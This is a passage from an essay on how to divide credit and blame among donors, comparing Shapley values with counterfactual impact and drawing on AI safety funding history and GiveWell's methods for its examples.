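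Jaan Tallinn also has a claim to credit, since he paid for the conference, which influenced both donors. If none of the projects would have happened without it, Tallinn and Musk share the credit for 29 projects, and all three donors share the credit for the other eight. Tallinn and Musk then get 46% each and Open Philanthropy 7%, though Tallinn supplied at most 2% of the money. This probably gives Tallinn too much credit, because Musk had worried about AI for years and might have given the money anyway.

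### James Martin and Open Philanthropy at Oxford

Martin's school gave FHI about £2.5 million, and Open Philanthropy awarded it up to £14.9 million in 2017 and 2018. Dividing the credit between these two donors in proportion to their funding would give Martin 14%. That share seems too low, since most of the institute's best-known work came before Open Philanthropy's first grant, and much of the later money remained unspent.

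Suppose FHI's work was worth 100 points in total, and 70 of those would have come about without Open Philanthropy. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the division of credit depends on what would have happened if Martin had refused.

| If Martin had refused | Martin | Stand-in donor | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would have paid | 85 | – | 15 |
| A stand-in would have paid, and shares the credit | 40 | 40 | 20 |
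| A stand-in would have paid, and gets no credit | 0 | – | 30 |

In the last row, nobody gets the other 70 points, because the value they represent would have existed anyway. The middle row gives 40 points to someone who paid nothing. Sempere accepted this result. In one of his examples, a charity buys $1 million of mosquito nets before a government agency can spend $500,000 on them, and the agency gets a quarter of the credit. The agency's share makes little sense as praise, but it reduces the charity's credit for something that would partly have happened without it.

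The first row seems closest to the truth. Sandberg wrote that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Martin also argued for the institute on his visits to Oxford. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, a study of the ethics of human enhancement, but that money was for a particular topic and would not have founded an institute. Another donor might have founded something similar several years later. If so, Martin deserves credit for the years gained, which included the writing of *Superintelligence*.

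First donors don't always deserve so much credit. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* compares a malaria programme in two places. GiveWell estimated that if it did not pay for the programme, the chance that one of the two big international malaria funders would was only 20% in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, but 65% in Togo. This is an important reason it rated the programme about 30 times as cost-effective as cash gifts in Sokoto, but only 11 times in Togo. A donor to AI safety in 2005 was in something like GiveWell's position in Sokoto. The 350 or so people who gave to MIRI in its 2025 fundraiser were closer to GiveWell's position in Togo, because Dustin Moskovitz soon gave more than MIRI expected to spend in a year.

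When a reader asked where such percentages came from, GiveWell called them "necessarily subjective guesses", but said it had sometimes checked whether programmes it turned down found other funders. Someone could do the same for the rejected applicants in the 2015 competition, though outsiders would have trouble because Open Philanthropy could not publish their proposals.

### Should donors use Shapley values?

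Sempere, who admitted to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", argued that donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good in total than they otherwise could. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 points, or each can fund a separate one worth 10. Each donor could claim all 15 points for the joint project, so both prefer it, although the separate projects would produce 20 points in total. Each donor's Shapley value for the joint project is only 7.5 points, so donors who maximised Shapley value would choose the separate projects.

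Counterfactual claims can also make results look cheaper than they are. If four organisations must each spend $5,000 to save a life, each can report that it saved a life for $5,000. Saving another life would cost $20,000, the figure that Shapley values give.

FHI's Toby Ord pointed out that using Shapley values to make decisions can lead donors to the wrong choice. Once the first donor has paid $1,000 towards the joint project, the second can add 15 points by completing it or 10 by funding a different one. But the second donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the other, so a donor who compared only those values would wrongly choose the other project. Ord suggested dividing credit only among people whose decisions are still open.

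*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay defending Shapley values, accepts Ord's condition but argues that large funders nearly always meet it. Even if other donors have already given this year, they will take a large funder's behaviour into account next year. A funder who always completes other people's projects also encourages them to start their own favourites and leave the funder to pay for the rest.

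A commenter on the essay answered with an example that applies to research. Three teams could each try to solve a problem, at a cost of 2 points and with a 50% chance of success. A solution is worth 8 points, however many teams find it. After costs, the expected value is

One team: 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2 points.

Two teams: 0.75 × 8 − 4 = 2 points.

Three teams: 0.875 × 8 − 6 = 1 point.

With three teams, each has a Shapley value of a third of a point. If every team with a positive value goes ahead, all three do, and the total falls from 2 points to 1. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that the teams should compare their Shapley value per dollar with their other options. This is sensible, but it makes the method harder to use, because a donor then has to estimate Shapley values for every option.

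The answer also depends on how contributors are counted. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates people and a charity sends reminders, which raise the number vaccinated by 500,000. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of these people if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that were all necessary. The calculation also requires a guess about what every possible group of contributors would have achieved, and with ten contributors there are 1,024 groups, including the empty one.

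Counterfactual impact is usually the better measure for a donor choosing the next grant, provided the other donors have settled their plans. Shapley values are better for dividing credit for a past joint success, as long as nobody takes the percentages too literally.

### Donors who attract or displace each other

GiveWell has changed its method over the years. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the changes with an imaginary charity that buys $5,000 of magic pills, leading a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, and the government's money would otherwise have saved 250.

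| Method | Calculation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs (2011) | $10,000 / 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half of the government's costs (2014–16) | $7,500 / 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved (from 2017) | $5,000 / 750 | $6.67 |
| Shapley value | $5,000 / 375 | $13.33 |

The last row, which is not GiveWell's, assumes that the charity could have done nothing useful alone, so the charity gets credit for half of the 750 extra lives and the government gets the rest. GiveWell's current method correctly answers a donor's practical question, but the government could use the same reasoning to claim credit for all 1,000 lives.

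The same subtraction applies to donors who attract other donors. The 2015 competition helped draw Open Philanthropy into AI, so Musk and Tallinn can share credit for its later grants, but only for the amount by which those grants did more good than whatever Open Philanthropy would have funded instead. Critics of the OpenAI grant would say that this amount was sometimes negative.

Donors may also hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes a donor who planned to give $1 million to a deworming charity and wanted it to raise more than GiveWell wanted it to. The charity would have raised $6.3 million if GiveWell had acted on what it knew of the plan, and $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet. GiveWell and the donor agreed on the midpoint, $6.8 million, so that donors would not regret being honest.

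GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) considered three policies for a large foundation. The foundation could fill whatever gap small donors left, which would give them a reason to stop donating. It could match their gifts, which would let them determine how much it gave. Or it could pay a fixed share. GiveWell chose the third policy and set the share at 50% for all but the most urgent needs. Open Philanthropy's plan to cover about half of MIRI's budget in 2017 was similar.

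Benjamin Hoffman, the critic of the OpenAI grant, argued in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that a fair share for such a rich foundation was probably above 80%. According to *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, Karnofsky replied that small donors' giving would grow more slowly if the foundation paid for everything. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out that a fixed share can still displace small donors if an unfilled gap carries over to the next year. A small donor's dollar then shrinks next year's gap by a dollar, so a foundation that pays half the gap gives 50 cents less.

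Good Ventures dropped the policy in 2016. Open Philanthropy later offered up to $3.5 million in matching funds to each of two funds connected with effective altruism. *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) reported that donors had used up the offer to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work among other things, but had used only $1.3 million of the offer to the other fund.

### Unpaid work and shared harm

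The calculations for the 2015 competition and FHI give no credit to the people who did the work. Volunteers ran most of the Future of Life Institute. If the volunteers together count as a fourth necessary contributor to the competition, they get 32% of the credit, Musk and Tallinn get 32% each, and Open Philanthropy's share falls to 5%.

Some staff gave up a lot of money or time. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom recalled that Carrick Flynn came to FHI with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. Another administrator, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. Researchers gave up income too. If each of MIRI's seven research fellows in 2016 could have earned $100,000 more in industry, together they gave up $700,000 a year, more than Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

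The 2015 competition probably had hidden contributors as well, perhaps universities or other funders that paid part of the projects' costs. Open Philanthropy noticed that many of the projects had only about $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost. The competition also capped universities' overhead charges at 15%.

The credit staff deserve depends partly on how easily someone else could have done the job. In Sempere's account, an organisation with one suitable applicant for a post shares the credit equally with that person. With three equally good applicants, the organisation gets 75% and each applicant about 8%. Very few people were able and willing to work on AI safety in 2005, so the early staff probably deserve a larger share than people who joined after the field became popular.

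Donors also have to divide harms by the same rule as benefits. Sempere imagined ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, where the first copy does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so nobody is to blame under the counterfactual test. Under Shapley values, each bears a tenth of the blame.

Suppose another donor would have given OpenAI the $30 million if Open Philanthropy had not, and that the money sped up the development of powerful AI. Under the counterfactual test, Open Philanthropy then bears none of the blame. Under Shapley values, with OpenAI itself counted as a necessary contributor, OpenAI bears two-thirds of the blame, and Open Philanthropy and the stand-in donor bear a sixth each. If responsibility is divided by money given, Open Philanthropy is responsible for 23% of whatever donations to the nonprofit caused, good or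 bad. A defender of the grant can choose any of these rules, but can't claim 23% of the credit for OpenAI's safety research under one rule and then use another to avoid any share of the harm.
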